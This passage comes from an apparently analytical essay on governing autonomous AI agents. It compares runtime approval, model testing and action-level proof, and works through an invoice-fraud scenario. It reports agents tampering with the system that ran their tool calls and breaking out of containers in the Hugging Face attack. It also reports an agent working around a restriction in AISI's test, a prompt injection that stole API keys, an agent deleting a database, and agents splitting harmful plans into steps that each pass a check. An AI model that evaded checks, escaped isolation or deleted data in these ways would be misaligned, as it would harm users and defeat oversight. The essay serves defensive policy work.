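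This approach avoids two of the main difficulties with regulating runtimes. Lawmakers don't need to define a runtime, because the requirement is the same for an agent, a simple script and a person. Nobody has to find out what is running on a private computer either. If a bank requires proof before it makes a payment, it can refuse a home-made agent that uses an open-weight model as easily as it can refuse Muse.

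This protection covers only actions that an outside system controls. An agent can delete its user's photographs without anyone's permission, and a hacker looks for a way around the system that requires proof. Someone also has to decide in advance which actions to restrict.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several other weaknesses. A signature proves who made a statement but not that it is true, so an attacker who takes over a source can sign false statements. The facts may also change before the action happens. An agent may divide a harmful plan into steps that each have proper proof. Gathering proof also takes time, so the method suits important actions better than routine ones. If a payment needs three sources, each available 99% of the time independently of the others, all three are available 0.99³ ≈ 97% of the time, and the hub would delay about three in every hundred honest payments.

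Salfeld-Nebgen has published a prototype but supports the idea with examples instead of measurements. The comparison with medicine is still useful because it shows that society already regulates many dangerous actions without first deciding how intelligent the actor is.

### Judging the whole path

Some harm is visible only in a series of actions. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. Either step may be harmless alone, but together they may leak confidential data. They propose checking each action against everything the agent has done so far in the task. Unlike Osogami's limit, which mainly concerns the length of a sequence, this method checks its contents.

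An organisation would write a set of policies. Before each action, every policy looks at the agent's identity, its path, the proposed action and a shared record of what the organisation's other agents have done. It then returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that the action would break the policy. For policies that return *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the overall score is

*v* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

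A low score lets the action go ahead, a medium score pauses the agent, perhaps to ask a person, and a high score ends the task. One sample policy becomes stricter about outgoing messages after the agent has read sensitive data. Another stops information from a bank's advisers from reaching its traders, even if it passes through two different agents.

Kaptein and colleagues show that ordinary permissions are a simple case of this scheme, in which the policy ignores the path. An agent with permission to read the database and send email can therefore always leak data. Written instructions to the model fall outside the scheme because they make a bad action less likely but can't stop one. Under the scheme, the system requests human approval when the path gives it a reason to. This could help with the problem in Anthropic's experiment, where testers became less careful as the requests piled up.

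The scores are less precise than they look. Kaptein and colleagues, who work at Kyvvu, a company developing such a system, acknowledge that its scores rate severity and that nobody has yet calibrated them against actual violation rates. The formula also treats the policies as independent, so it counts a fact twice if two policies respond to it. Many low scores can also combine into a high one. If 20 policies each return 5%, the overall score is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%, which may be enough for the system to stop the action.

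A more serious difficulty is that an agent with a command line may take actions that the system does not observe. Kaptein and colleagues therefore say that risky agents should run code only in a controlled environment, if at all. They assume that agents do not plan around the checks, which already looks doubtful because the agents in the Hugging Face attack tampered with the system that ran their tool calls. The method also covers only one organisation's agents, and no one has worked out how several companies would share the records.

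### Paying an invoice

Suppose a company asks an agent to pay a £4,800 invoice from its printing firm. Under the rule on proof, the hub needs a statement from the purchasing system confirming the order, one from the warehouse confirming the delivery, and one from the supplier register confirming that the bank account belongs to the printing firm.

The path check has three policies. One gives a payment a score of 5% because the task is fairly long. Another gives it 20% if the agent has read an email from outside the company, and the third gives it 70% if the agent has changed the supplier's bank details during the same task. The check refers any payment with a score above 50% to the finance manager.

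A thief who has broken into the printer's email account sends the company an invoice with a different bank account number. In another version, the email also asks the company to update its records, and the agent updates them.

| Version | What the agent tries to do | Independent proof | Path check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine invoice | Pay the usual account | All three sources agree, and the hub pays the printer | 24%, so the printer gets the money |
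| False account number | Pay the new account | The register does not recognise the account, and the hub refuses | 24%, so the thief gets the money |
| False number and a request to update records | Change the register, then pay the new account | All three sources agree, and the hub pays the thief | 77%, so the finance manager has to decide |

The formula gives a score of 1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.24 without the change of bank details and 1 − 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.3 ≈ 0.77 with it.

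Each check catches one fraud and misses the other. Independent proof uses a fact from outside the task, the printer's real account number, but it fails if the agent has corrupted the source of that fact. The path check flags the suspicious change of details but has no information about who owns the account.

A careful company could close both gaps, but it would have to anticipate both frauds. It could require the printer's bank to confirm any change to the register, and add a policy that compares each payment with earlier ones.

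A rule on runtimes would require the user to approve the payment in all three versions. The request would show the right supplier and amount each time, and only the account number would differ. Some people would check it, but most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved much more obviously dangerous commands.

### Five routes to harm under three rules

The table applies three rules to the main cases of harm by unattended agents. The runtime rule requires a person to approve listed high-risk actions and review long runs. It exempts developers' tests only if they are isolated from outsiders. The model rule requires tests before release and lets a government withdraw a model. Under the action rule, listed irreversible acts require independent proof, and organisations also check their own agents' paths.

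| Route and case | Rule on runtimes | Rule on models | Rule on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user: theft from about 200 organisations | Missed, because the thief approves the agent's requests | Reduced, because safeguards would hinder some attacks, but thieves can switch to open-weight models | Reduced, if bulk exports of data required more than a stolen login |
| Misread goal: deletion of PocketOS's database | Reduced, because an attentive user might have refused the command | Missed, because tests before release are unlikely to reveal a rare mistake on one company's system | Prevented, if deletion required proof of a separate backup |
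| Prompt injection: theft of an AI company's API keys | Reduced, because a person might have noticed the keys leaving | Reduced, because tests could favour models that resist planted instructions, but attackers can invent new ones | Reduced, because a path check could stop outgoing messages after the agent reads a key |
| Working around a restriction: AISI's test of Mythos 5 | Prevented, if AISI had isolated the agents | Missed, because the government had already cleared the model | Prevented in the worst run, where the project's maintainer had to approve the change and refused |
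| Many agents together: the attack on Hugging Face | Reduced, because isolation would have been compulsory, but agents broke out of their containers | Missed, because OpenAI had not released the model | Mostly missed, because intruders don't ask for permission, though a check across all the agents might have raised an alarm |

These are judgements about what would probably have happened if people had obeyed the rules. The model rule does worst partly because the table contains only harm by agents. It would do much better if the table included people asking a chatbot how to make a weapon. The rule would also do better against the Hugging Face attack if it covered models used inside the company. LawAI, a legal research organisation, wants governments to have more information about such internal use, mandatory reports of serious incidents and clear powers to respond.

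The rules can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Tsipursky suggests that safeguards should increase with an agent's authority, so that one with access to payroll faces stricter requirements than one that summarises memos. Tests of the model could help set those requirements. A model that often attacks outsiders in simulations might be available for conversation but run as an agent only in isolation. That would be less disruptive than the June order, which removed two models from every use. A model could still be withdrawn in an emergency, when there is no time to contact millions of users.

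Human approval can add little when an independent check already stops most dangerous actions. If the check stops 90% of them and a person reviews the rest, refusing 13.6% as Anthropic's testers did, the share stopped rises only to 1 − 0.1 × 0.864 ≈ 91%. Reviewing payments that a bank has already checked also uses up the person's attention. People should therefore mostly review actions for which no outside source can supply proof, such as deleting files on the user's own computer or sending a message to a stranger.

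Of the three rules, only the one on runtimes covers those actions, and only it limits how long an agent works before somebody looks at the result. Premise 6 is false if it means that no other rule does better, because independent proof would have protected PocketOS more reliably than an approval step. The weaker version holds, but mainly for honest users and hosted agents, because a rule on runtimes is hard to enforce against anyone else.
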